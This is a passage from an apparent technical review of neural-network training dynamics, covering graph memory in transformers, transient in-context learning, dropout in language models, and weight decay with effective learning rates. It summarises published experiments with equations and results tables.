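A lookup stores the graph's edges in the matrix W and uses the embeddings Φ as arbitrary labels, whereas a geometric memory stores the graph in the positions of the embeddings. In a ring of 15 nodes, for example, a lookup records that nodes 1 and 2 are neighbours but treats nodes 3 and 8 as equally unrelated to node 1. If the embeddings instead lie evenly around a circle, their similarity to node 1 (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.91 for node 2, 0.67 for node 3 and −0.98 for node 8. These embeddings also show how far apart other nodes are, even though the training data cover only neighbours.

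### Why the usual explanations fall short

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same kind of map-like structure in networks trained only on edges, not whole paths. When they then trained these networks to find paths, accuracy on unseen arms rose to a high level before dropping again.

The model also had enough capacity to store the edges in a table. On small graphs, the same architecture memorised every edge when the researchers froze the embeddings and trained only the middle layer. With wide layers and a high learning rate, the table formed faster than the map, taking two steps rather than 100 or more.

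The remaining candidate is simplicity, as in modular addition, but here neither a table nor a map is clearly simpler. A table grows with the number of edges and a map with the number of nodes, and a ring has as many edges as nodes. For 15 nodes, the researchers' formulas give about 87 bits for a map, compared with about 59 for a table of edges in one direction or 117 for both. The squared norm of the map is at least 15, while that of the table is at most 15 for one direction or 30 for both.

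The norm comparison is inconclusive because, for the table, it counts only the matrix W and leaves out the embeddings, which also contribute to the norm when the network trains them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that a subtler measure, such as the flatness of the loss surface, might still distinguish the two solutions.

Explicit regularisers do strengthen the map. The researchers trained a three-layer linear network on the ring with initial embeddings of standard deviation 1 and a low learning rate. Without weight decay or dropout, it learned a plain lookup table. Adding a weight decay of 10 made the storage more geometric. A dropout probability of 0.4 did too, but that run also used a higher learning rate, and a high enough learning rate had a similar effect without either regulariser.

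With initial embeddings of standard deviation 0.02, the usual choice for GPT models, a map formed without weight decay or dropout. Explicit regularisation is therefore unnecessary, at least on a graph this small; the large star graphs were always trained with a weight decay of 0.01. The results also show that the initialisation scale can determine whether a model forms a table or a map, just as it can determine whether a model memorises or composes. The scale may partly explain why a map forms, but it is still unclear why small initial embeddings favour one.

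### A spectral explanation

Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for the origin of the map in a simpler network that has only embeddings, with the score between two nodes equal to the dot product of their embeddings. If the rows of V are the embeddings, each step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes them by

ΔV = s · C · V, where C = (N − P) + (N − P)ᵀ

Here s is the learning rate, N contains the true probabilities of each neighbour, and P contains the predicted ones. For this analysis, they assume that the embeddings start out nearly perpendicular and long enough that each node mainly predicts itself.

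Any arrangement of embeddings is a sum of patterns across the graph, the eigenvectors of C. Some change gradually from node to node and others flip back and forth between neighbours. Each step multiplies a pattern by 1 + sμ, where μ is its eigenvalue, so patterns with negative eigenvalues shrink. On a ring of 15 nodes, the starting values are

μ = 2cos(2πk/15) − 2

where k is the number of waves around the ring. The broadest pattern, with k = 1, has μ = −0.17, and the finest, with k = 7, has μ = −3.96. The finest therefore begins to shrink about 23 times as fast. As training continues, the eigenvalues rise towards zero, and those of the broadest patterns get there first. Training then leaves mainly these patterns, and the two patterns with k = 1 are exactly the coordinates of points on a circle.

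This selection does not require weight decay, a narrow layer or training on longer paths. In the experiments, it occurred with embeddings of 100 dimensions, far more than the small graphs required. The mathematical argument is informal, and one step, that the patterns stay the same during training, is based on observation.

The simple network also lacks the separate matrix in which a transformer can store a lookup table. The analysis therefore shows how a map can emerge from local facts, but not why a deeper network would replace a table with a map. Transformers' maps were less tidy than the simple network's, and the researchers suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of storage. They have tested this only on artificial graphs with small and medium-sized models, so it is unclear whether language models store facts from ordinary text in the same way.

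## Learning from the prompt: an ability that appears and fades

In most of the tasks so far, longer training moved networks from memorised answers towards a general rule, but the reverse can also happen. A transformer can learn to take answers from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (in-context learning). With further training, it may lose this ability and rely instead on associations stored in its weights (in-weights learning).

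### One label in two places

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 1,600 handwritten characters, with 20 drawings of each. Each character kept its own label throughout training. A training sequence showed eight drawings with their labels, followed by a ninth drawing for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and three others showed a second character, so the network could not simply pick the most frequent label.

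A network could solve this by finding a matching drawing in the prompt and copying its label, or by memorising all 1,600 labels. Both strategies give the right answer in training, so the researchers tested each one separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network four drawings each of two characters and labelled the characters 0 and 1 at random in every sequence, so memorised labels didn't help and guessing would score 50%. To test in-weights learning, they kept the usual labels but left the ninth drawing's character out of the prompt, so there was no matching label to copy.

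The main network had 12 layers and an internal width of 64, and trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy rose to a peak, then gradually disappeared, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the decline in in-context accuracy could not be seen from the loss. Earlier work with the same set-up missed the decline because it stopped training at 500,000 steps, before the peak.

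The ability lasted longer with more characters or a wider network, but making the network deeper did not consistently help. It also lasted longer with a moderately skewed mix of common and rare characters, but never appeared when the skew was extreme.

### Penalising the whole network or part of it

Singh and colleagues then added an L2 penalty to the loss. As they raised its strength towards 0.0001, in-context learning faded more slowly and then stopped fading, at least for as long as they trained. In some of these runs, in-weights learning faded instead. Above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, but in-weights accuracy never rose above zero, which suggests that the penalty was too strong for either strategy.

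They concluded that in-context learning needs a smaller parameter norm than in-weights learning. In the terms used for modular addition, in-context learning would be the more efficient circuit. However, they inferred this from the effect of the penalty and did not measure either circuit's norm.

Singh and colleagues suggest that in-weights learning wins out without a penalty because attention never focuses perfectly on the matching drawings. On this view, copying always leaves a little cross-entropy loss that stored labels can remove, and a suitable L2 penalty outweighs this small advantage of memorising.

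The effect of the penalty depended on which part of the network it applied to. In-context learning still faded when the penalty applied only to the attention layers, which find and copy labels. It lasted longer when the penalty applied only to the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, or only to the network that processes the drawings.

### A model with one weight for copying

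Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, developed a simple model of this competition. In their task, each item is a random vector with one of two labels, and an exact copy of the item to be labelled always appears in the prompt. The model adds two scores for the right label: m, from a feed-forward part that memorises, and w, from an attention part that copies. Once the model has learned to copy, its loss with an L2 penalty of strength λ on w is approximately

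L ≈ c · e⁻ʷ + ½λw²

Here c is the average of e⁻ᵐ over the training items. It starts near 1 and falls towards zero as the feed-forward part memorises them. Gradient descent changes w at the rate

dw/dt = c · e⁻ʷ − λw

Without a penalty, only the first term remains, and it is always positive. The copying weight therefore keeps growing, though more and more slowly, and in-context learning lasts even after the model has memorised the data.

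With a penalty, w settles where the two terms balance, at w · eʷ = c/λ. As memorising reduces c, there is less error to push w up, while the penalty still pulls it down. The table shows the balance for λ = 0.001. The last column gives the probability of the right label for a new item if only the attention part contributes.

| c | Copying weight w | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
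| 0.1 | 3.39 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 52% |

The ability fades when c is about as small as λ. This takes a long time because successful copying removes most of the error that drives memorising. The ability may fade sooner in practice than in the table, because the feed-forward part also produces confident but arbitrary scores for new items.

Nguyen and Reddy tested the theory on a one-layer transformer. In-context learning faded when they applied stronger weight decay to the attention layer than to the feed-forward part, and it faded sooner as they increased that decay. The theory also predicts that the number of training items needed for in-context learning to appear grows as the prompt length to the power 1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41.

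### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Penalties preserved in-context learning in one study and destroyed it in the other, in large part because they affected different parts of the network.

| Study | Penalty | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | None | Fades |
| | Whole network, up to 0.0001 | Lasts longer or does not fade |
| | Attention layers only | Fades |
| | Feed-forward layers only | Lasts longer |
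| Nguyen and Reddy, simple model | None | Lasts |
| | Copying weight only | Fades |

A penalty on the feed-forward layers hinders memorising, while one on the attention layers weakens copying. A penalty on the whole network does both, so its effect depends on which part it impairs more. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that this may explain the puzzling results of the earlier study.

Nguyen and Reddy's model cannot explain why in-context learning faded without any penalty in the earlier experiments, because the model rules this out. A difference between the tasks may explain the discrepancy. Nguyen and Reddy's prompts contained an exact copy of the item to be labelled, whereas the earlier prompts contained different drawings of the same character, which are harder to match.

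### Strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers on 12,800 character classes, with two labelled drawings in each prompt. In-context learning again appeared and then faded, but it lasted when the prompt contained an exact copy of the drawing that the network had to label. It also showed no sign of fading with exact copies in the larger 12-layer set-up from 2023.

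They also found that pure in-weights learning did not replace the lost ability. Without the right label in the prompt, the small network's accuracy was 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing. The final strategy was a hybrid, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning. Suppose a character had the label 24 in training, and the prompt attaches 24 to a different character. Asked about the first character, the network still answers 24, because it has stored the link between that character and its label, but it needs the label to appear in the prompt. When choosing between the two labels in the prompt, it was right 98.7% of the time on this test.

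Both strategies use the second layer to copy a label from the prompt to the output, but they differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, each label's position takes in information from the drawing before it, so the second layer can select the label attached to a matching drawing. In the hybrid strategy, each label's position attends mainly to itself, and the second layer selects the label that belonged to the character in training. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the network's behaviour barely changed, so the switch between strategies took place in the first layer.

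This sharing helps to explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had ended with the hybrid strategy. They also tried second layers from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences helped, but earlier and later ones did not. The hybrid strategy can support in-context learning when it is partly developed, but prevents it from appearing once fully developed.

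Singh and colleagues summarised this mixture of competition and cooperation in a toy loss:

(E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ that of the hybrid strategy. The vector a represents the parts that only in-context learning uses, and d the parts that only the hybrid uses. Both errors also depend on shared parts, so progress on one strategy can help the other. The last term penalises keeping both a and d. Since d has more components, the hybrid strategy develops more slowly, and in-context learning develops first. But if μ is above zero, perfect in-context learning still leaves some loss unless E₂ is also zero. The hybrid strategy eventually replaces in-context learning, and a shrinks to zero.

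With μ = 0, the faster strategy stays. This result led the researchers to try exact copies, which remove the disadvantage of imperfect matching. The toy loss does not penalise overall weight size, so it shows how in-context learning could fade without weight decay. It also casts doubt on Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that the two strategies use separate parts of the network, at least for transformers with more than one layer.

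### Stopping early or adding a penalty

Early stopping can preserve in-context learning, but the training loss does not show when to stop, so developers need to test the ability separately during training. They may also have to give up further reductions in loss. If they later resume training on the same data, the ability can fade again.

A permanent penalty removes the need to choose a stopping time, but its strength and the part of the network it affects both matter. In the 2023 experiments, penalties that preserved in-context learning left little or no in-weights learning. Stopping training at the right time could preserve both kinds of learning, especially when some characters were much more common than others. The two methods therefore give different results here, although they give nearly the same results in simple regression.

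### Trading fit against complexity

Bayesian accounts explain the change of strategy more generally. They start from the idea that a network initially favours a simple solution and accepts a more complex one once enough data support it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied prompts containing pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule. A network could estimate any such rule from the prompt or memorise the limited set of rules used in training. In Bayesian theory, the preferred solution after n examples is the one with the lower value of approximately

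n · loss + C · log n

where C measures the solution's complexity. Suppose that memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises C by 50. The general solution is then preferable up to about 55,000 examples. If memorising lowers the loss by only 0.005, the change comes at about 117,000.

Carroll and colleagues found the expected pattern in two-layer transformers. With 16 to 128 training rules, the networks moved towards the general solution and then towards the memorised set. With 362 or more, they stayed with the general solution. Measured complexity rose with the number of memorised rules, as the theory requires, but unexpectedly levelled off above 32. The theory also predicts that networks will always memorise eventually, and the researchers could not determine why those trained on many rules did not.

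Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this idea into quantitative predictions. They expressed the log-odds of memorising over the general solution after N training steps as

γN¹⁻ᵅ · ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the loss. ΔK is the difference in complexity, which they estimated by compressing the code and data for each solution and raising the compressed sizes to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour. The formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions across many versions of a linear regression task, and almost as much on two other tasks.

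Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time at which the general solution fades:

N = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

With more training tasks, memorising becomes more complex and offers a smaller advantage, so this time grows faster than the number of tasks. Experiments broadly confirmed this prediction, except for the last two measured times. Widening the feed-forward layers increased memorising, and the fitted complexity penalty fell.

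Neither formula includes an explicit regulariser, so neither predicts how weight decay changes the timing. Carroll and colleagues note that their trade-off does not explain grokking, in which the model shifts towards the simpler solution.

### Does the ability fade in language models?

In models trained on ordinary text, whether learning from the prompt fades depends on which ability researchers measure. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tested whether a model's internal signals identified nouns and adjectives from their positions in sentences such as "The dog is happy". They replaced both words with random vectors, so the sentence structure was the only clue. In MultiBERTs, a set of models trained to fill in missing words, accuracy rose early and then fell to chance. The ability also faded in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next token. With familiar words,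 the models came to rely more on the words themselves and less on their positions, but more slowly.

Anand and colleagues report that L2 regularisation does not preserve the ability to handle completely new words, but that repeatedly resetting the word vectors during training did so in a small model on an artificial task. The resets worked because the model could not rely on what those vectors stored. When the researchers stopped the resets after an initial period, the model used stored information for common words and context for rare ones.

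Other abilities persist or grow. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that two OLMo-2 models could copy a repeated label from the prompt at every checkpoint tested, up to about 4 trillion training tokens. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up word endings and asked for a combination that the prompt had not shown. Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, the requested meaning began to influence OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the closest example did, but accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. Some other models showed temporary reversals.

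*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger swings. In one test, OLMo3-32B was given subtraction and addition problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, in that order, followed by a problem whose answer was not 4. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Models also switched back and forth between following reversed sentiment labels in the prompt and using the labels' usual meanings.

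Scores on ordinary tests stayed stable, and a single further training step hardly changed the behaviour. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which prevails. These repeated reversals do not fit a single, permanent change from in-context to in-weights learning. Determining whether weight decay contributed to them would require comparing runs that differ only in the amount of decay, rather than checkpoints from a single run.

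## Dropout in language models

Dropout became standard when language models were recurrent networks trained many times over on small datasets. Developers of large language models have since largely stopped using it, because they train their models on most text only once.

### Random noise and memory

In a recurrent network such as an LSTM, dropout can erase what the network has stored. If a stored value passes through 50% dropout at every step, it has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving ten steps. If it survives, the rescaling that keeps its average unchanged has multiplied it by 1,024, and the network can't use a value this erratic.

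Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, avoided the problem by applying dropout only to connections between layers, not to those between time steps. In a network with L layers, information then goes through dropout L + 1 times, however many time steps it crosses.

They tested this on Penn Treebank, which has about 930,000 training words. Results on it are usually given as perplexity, e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 80 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words.

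Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, also dropped the recurrent signals, but switched off the same units for a whole sequence so that the remaining units could carry information from beginning to end. Gal and Ghahramani dropped words in the same way, so if "the" was dropped, every "the" in the sequence was dropped.

| Training method | Units per layer | Test perplexity |
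|---|---|---|
| No dropout (Zaremba and colleagues) | 200 | 114.5 |
| Dropout between layers | 1,500 | 78.4 |
| One mask per sequence | 1,500 | 75.2 |
| One mask per sequence, predictions averaged over 1,000 masks | 1,500 | 73.4 |

Dropout allowed larger networks to outperform smaller ones. In Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, increasing the width from 650 to 1,500 units raised perplexity from 121.7 to 127.4 without dropout, but lowered it from 79.7 to 75.2 when dropout used one mask per sequence.

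Keeping the mask fixed may matter less than these results suggest. In *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) tuned LSTMs much more carefully and found that a fixed mask lowered test perplexity by only about one point, from 56.9 to 56.0 in the larger of two networks. *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) describes another way to drop recurrent signals while preserving long-term memory.

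### Averaging, uncertainty and co-dependence

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, gave two explanations of why dropout works. One is that it trains a huge number of smaller networks with shared weights, and the full network averages their predictions. For a network with one hidden layer and 50% dropout, this is exactly true. If mⱼ is 1 when hidden unit j is on and 0 when it is off, each smaller network gives answer c the log-probability

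log p(c) = Σⱼ mⱼhⱼwⱼ(c) − log Z(m)

Here hⱼ is the unit's signal, wⱼ(c) is its weight for answer c, and Z(m) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging over all masks replaces each mⱼ with ½, and the last term is the same for every answer. The full network with its output weights halved therefore gives the geometric mean of all the smaller networks' predictions, rescaled to add up to 1. This is only approximate in deeper networks.

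Zaremba and colleagues' results partly support this account. Averaging ten LSTMs trained without dropout gave a perplexity of 80.0, slightly worse than the 78.4 of a single large LSTM with dropout. But averaging ten large LSTMs with dropout reduced perplexity to 69.5, so dropout does not provide all the benefits of averaging separately trained networks.

Hinton and colleagues' other explanation is that dropout prevents co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with particular other units. Because dropout may remove those other units, each unit has to be useful in many combinations. In networks that recognised handwritten digits, dropout produced simpler features that looked like pen strokes. This fits the explanation but does not show that the simpler features caused the better performance.

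Gal and Ghahramani instead interpret dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, which treats the weights as uncertain. They approximate the probable weights with a distribution q, in which each row of a weight matrix is close to zero with probability δ and close to its trained values otherwise. Training minimises

average loss under q + KL(q ‖ prior)

In the variational interpretation of dropout, the training objective includes a KL divergence between q, the approximate posterior over the weights, and the prior. This term works approximately like an L2 penalty. A sequence model uses the same weights at every step, so drawing them from q once per sequence applies the same dropout mask at every step.

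Melis and colleagues showed that the theory also allows a new mask at every step. They cite Ian Osband's objection that uncertainty about the weights should shrink as data accumulate but cannot if the dropout probability is fixed.

Their experiments suggest that averaging over random dropout masks improves predictions mainly by giving rare words more probability, an explanation that does not require a Bayesian interpretation. On Penn Treebank, averaging reduced validation perplexity from 60.9 to 57.3. Leaving dropout off and instead making the output probabilities less extreme reduced it to 57.5.

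### Deriving the penalty

Dropout may also work by penalising sensitivity to noise. Wei and colleagues extended the calculation that Wager and colleagues had made for one-layer classifiers to deep networks. With dropout probability δ, each signal hⱼ changes by an amount εⱼ, which is −hⱼ with probability δ and hⱼδ/(1 − δ) otherwise. The average change is zero, and its variance is hⱼ²δ/(1 − δ). A second-order expansion of the loss ℓ gives

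ℓ(h + ε) ≈ ℓ(h) + Σⱼ gⱼεⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ Cⱼₖεⱼεₖ

where gⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to hⱼ and Cⱼₖ contains the second derivatives. Averaged over random masks, the slope term disappears because each εⱼ averages zero. Products of different changes also disappear, because the network drops each signal independently. The expected loss therefore rises by

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σⱼ Cⱼⱼhⱼ²

This is the explicit effect of dropout, because it changes the loss that training minimises on average.

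In a deep network, Cⱼⱼ can be negative, which makes it a poor penalty. Wei and colleagues kept only the part that comes from turning logits into probabilities. This part is the variance of hⱼ's effect on the logits of the possible next words, with each word weighted by its predicted probability. If hⱼ moves every logit equally, it adds no penalty, because the probabilities stay the same.

If only two words are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and hⱼ changes the gap between their logits at rate b, the variance is p(1 − p)b². This is 0.25b² when the words are equally likely and about 0.01b² when one has a probability of 99%. The penalty for the same sensitivity is therefore about 25 times as large when the prediction is uncertain.

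The implicit effect is the benefit of noisy updates described earlier. With a single random mask, the slope term Σⱼ gⱼεⱼ remains and pushes the weights in a random direction. Wei and colleagues used this term to create artificial noise that could replace dropout's.

### Replacing dropout

The expansion assumes small changes, but dropout removes whole signals, so Wei and colleagues tested whether their substitutes worked in practice. They used an LSTM set-up based on *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) and set the strength of both substitutes using the theory rather than tuning.

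| Training on Penn Treebank | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 112.0 |
| Sensitivity penalty with all words weighted equally | 108.8 |
| Derived penalty | 84.5 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |
| Derived penalty and artificial noise | 73.0 |

The penalty provided most of the improvement over L2, and the noise the rest. Weighting all words equally, instead of focusing on uncertain predictions, removed most of the benefit. The two substitutes also matched dropout on WikiText-2, which has about 2.1 million tokens, although training took around three times as long.

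The noise from dropout mattered less with more data. On WikiText-103, which has 103 million tokens, a transformer reached a perplexity of 29.5 without regularisation, 23.4 with dropout and 24.1 with the derived penalty alone. Averaging each update over four dropout masks, which reduces the noise, gave 23.1, so the noise did not help at this scale. On a fifth of the data, the same averaging raised perplexity from 46.1 to 47.4.

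These results are strong evidence that the penalty and noise account for dropout's effect on perplexity. They do not show that the networks learned the same internal solution. They also do not rule out the other explanations, since a sensitivity penalty could be how dropout reduces co-adaptation.

In *Explicit Dropout*, Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) derived similar penalties for separate parts of a transformer and tested them on images, video and audio, but not language. On CIFAR-10, a penalty on the feed-forward layers gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for random dropout in the same layers. Adding a penalty on the queries or keys, which determine where attention goes, lowered accuracy to about 84%.

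Dropout noise also does not replace the noise from training on small batches of examples. In *Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Natural Language Processing*, Lei, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs on Penn Treebank with different batch sizes. With dropout, test perplexity was 89.2 when each update used one example and 104.0 when it used 50. Without dropout, the figures were 135.4 and 138.3. Dropout therefore lowered perplexity by a quarter to a third in this experiment, although Lei and colleagues conclude that it does not greatly affect generalisation.

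### One pass over the data

When a model sees each piece of text only once, it has little opportunity to overfit. Every batch is unseen text, so reducing the ordinary loss on it directly improves expected performance on new text. The penalty from dropout pulls training away from that goal. Consistent with this, GPT-2 used a dropout probability of 0.1, while the later Llama 2 used no dropout.

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) compared models trained with and without dropout. They trained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters to predict the next token, using a dropout probability of 0 or 0.3, and BERT models to fill in missing words, using a probability of 0 or 0.1.

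The BERT and Pythia models both had a lower loss on held-out text when trained without dropout. The Pythia models also did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, across 67 grammatical phenomena. After fine-tuning, the BERT models trained without dropout did better at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Fine-tuning used dropout in every case, so the differences came from pretraining. The paper plots these scores over training but does not list final values. In a separate comparison using the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a dropout probability of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

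These runs were small compared with the training of current language models. The paper gives their length as 1.5 million steps in one place and roughly 220,000 in another. The larger Pythia model used batches of only four sequences, so its updates were noisy even without dropout. Dropout might harm performance less with the much larger batches that developers normally use.

Results for smaller models are similar but less uniform. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 50 million parameters for 30,000 steps on OpenWebText, a dataset large enough that the models underfitted.

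| Dropout on OpenWebText | Perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 77% |
| 0.1 throughout | 2.34 | 78% |
| 0.1, fading to zero over 5,000 steps | 2.26 | 77% |
| 0.1 for 5,000 steps, then none | 2.33 | 76% |

Constant dropout made perplexity slightly worse but did not lower the grammar score. On Simple English Wikipedia, which was small enough for the models to overfit, the same dropout reduced perplexity from 2.26 to 1.88 and raised the grammar score from 65% to 69%. Dropout's value therefore depends on whether the model is overfitting, even when its size and architecture stay the same.

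### Using dropout only at the start

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* that dropout can help even a model that underfits, as long as it is turned off early in training. Their evidence came from image models. Without dropout, a small vision transformer reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Dropout throughout training cut this to 67.9%, while dropout only early in training raised it to 74.3% and lowered the final training loss from 3.443 to 3.394.

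They attribute this to more consistent updates. During roughly the first 1,000 steps, dropout made the gradients from different batches point in more similar directions, closer to the gradient for the whole dataset. The network took smaller steps but moved further from its starting weights. After that point, dropout made the gradients less accurate.

This benefit did not carry over to the Pythia models. Liu, Bauer and Manning used dropout for the first 35% of training and then switched it off, and these models did worse than those trained without it. Hillier and colleagues also found that stopping dropout abruptly hurt, but reducing it gradually gave a small improvement, from 2.29 to 2.26. They had not tested whether this held for other optimisers or model sizes. Liu, Bauer and Manning tried only an abrupt stop, so their result does not rule out a small benefit from a gradual reduction.

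The proposed mechanism is also in doubt for language models. Hillier and colleagues report that dropout made gradient directions more variable throughout training, especially near the start. But their printed formula appears to average how similar the gradients are, whereas Liu, Xu and colleagues averaged how different they are. If Hillier and colleagues did measure similarity, the higher values they found with dropout would mean more consistent gradients, which would support the original explanation.

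### Where a model stores facts

If dropout stops units from relying on one another, a model might store several independent copies of a fact, which would let it recall the fact when some signals are missing. Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that this would make facts harder to change, because an edit would have to change every copy.

They tested how easily they could edit facts in the BERT models. Their data expressed each fact in several phrasings. They swapped the answers among facts of the same type, edited the model to give the new answers, and checked whether it also gave them for phrasings not used in editing. One editing method, MEND, trains a small network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a targeted change to the weights. After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, by a statistically significant margin. The other method, ReFT, adjusts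 the model's activations instead of its weights, and it worked about equally well with and without dropout.

This is only indirect evidence for multiple copies, because the researchers did not look for copies inside the models. Models trained without dropout were also better at filling in missing words, and this or some other difference could have made their gradients more useful to MEND. A more direct test would be to disable parts of each model and count how many must be disabled before it loses a fact.

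Experiments of that kind have found backup mechanisms, but these can arise without dropout. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small identifies the person receiving something in a sentence. When the researchers disabled all the attention heads they had identified as copying that person's name to the output, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suggested that dropout during training had caused this, but did not test it.

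McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer and partly made up for the loss.

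*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models across several families and sizes compensate when some of their components are disabled. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. Dropout might strengthen this effect, but measuring its contribution would require disabling the same components in models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

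## Weight decay in single-pass pretraining: step size and averaging

Large language models rarely overfit text they see only once, but developers still train them with weight decay. In many runs, weight decay lowers the training loss, which a penalty against overfitting would normally raise.

D'Angelo and colleagues concluded that weight decay helps by changing the course of training. They wrote in their abstract that it is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", though they wrote "seldom" in their conclusion. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText for 50,000 steps. Even without decay, its loss was almost the same on training text and new text, so there was no overfitting to prevent. A decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss, though it raised the loss earlier in the run and helped only towards the end. An L2 penalty had the same effect,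 and decay also helped when they used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam.

### Reproducing the effect without decay

D'Angelo and colleagues measured step size relative to the weights using the effective learning rate, s/‖w‖, where s is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the parameter norm. They recorded this rate in runs with weight decay, then trained a model without decay, adjusting its learning rate so that its effective learning rate matched. Its loss followed the same curve throughout training, which is expected if weight decay affects the loss only through step size.

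Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, found the same pattern across several optimisers, architectures, datasets and model sizes. When they matched the effective learning rate, loss curves typically differed by a few thousandths, less than the difference they measured between random seeds. Models with the same loss can still differ in other ways, such as the rank of their attention matrices or how well they learn new tasks.

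D'Angelo and colleagues explain the late benefit as a trade-off between bias and variance. For a linear model trained with noisy gradients, the loss above the minimum after t steps is at most about

(1 − sμ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + sσ²

Here w₀ is the starting point, w* the best solution, μ the smallest curvature of the loss and σ² the amount of gradient noise. The first term, the bias, is what remains of the starting error, and the second, the variance, is the error that noise keeps adding. Larger steps remove the bias faster but increase the variance.

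Suppose that μ, σ² and the initial squared distance all equal 1. Two runs use step sizes of 0.01 and 0.003 for 2,000 steps, then one-tenth of those sizes for another 2,000:

| Initial step size | Bound after 2,000 steps | Bound after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0024 |
| 0.003 | 0.0055 | 0.0033 |

The run with larger steps has a higher loss at first because of noise, but it has removed more of the starting error. Once the steps shrink, the noise fades and this run ends with a lower loss. The loss curves with and without weight decay cross in the same way, although the bound does not apply to transformers.

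Decay also prevented failures at low numerical precision, which the matched schedule did not. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 7 bits for the fraction of a number, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format, so the smallest number above 1 that it can store is about 1.008. In bfloat16, the run with the matched schedule and no decay diverged. In a separate test with longer passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay diverged late in training and did not recover, while training in 32-bit stayed stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 prevented the failure but slowed training. Adding decay at the higher rate also prevented it and gave a better final loss.

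### How far the weights turn at each step

Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. For many weight matrices, doubling every weight therefore leaves the output almost unchanged, and only the direction of the weights matters. Weight decay can still affect training, because the size of the weights determines how much each update changes their direction.

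Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated this turning rate for a network in which noise dominates the gradients. Random updates are on average perpendicular to the current weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem they make the weight vector longer. For C weights trained with AdamW, the squared length changes at each step to about

(1 − sλ)²‖w‖² + s²C

where λ is the decay. Growth and shrinkage balance when

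‖w‖ ≈ √(sC/(2λ))

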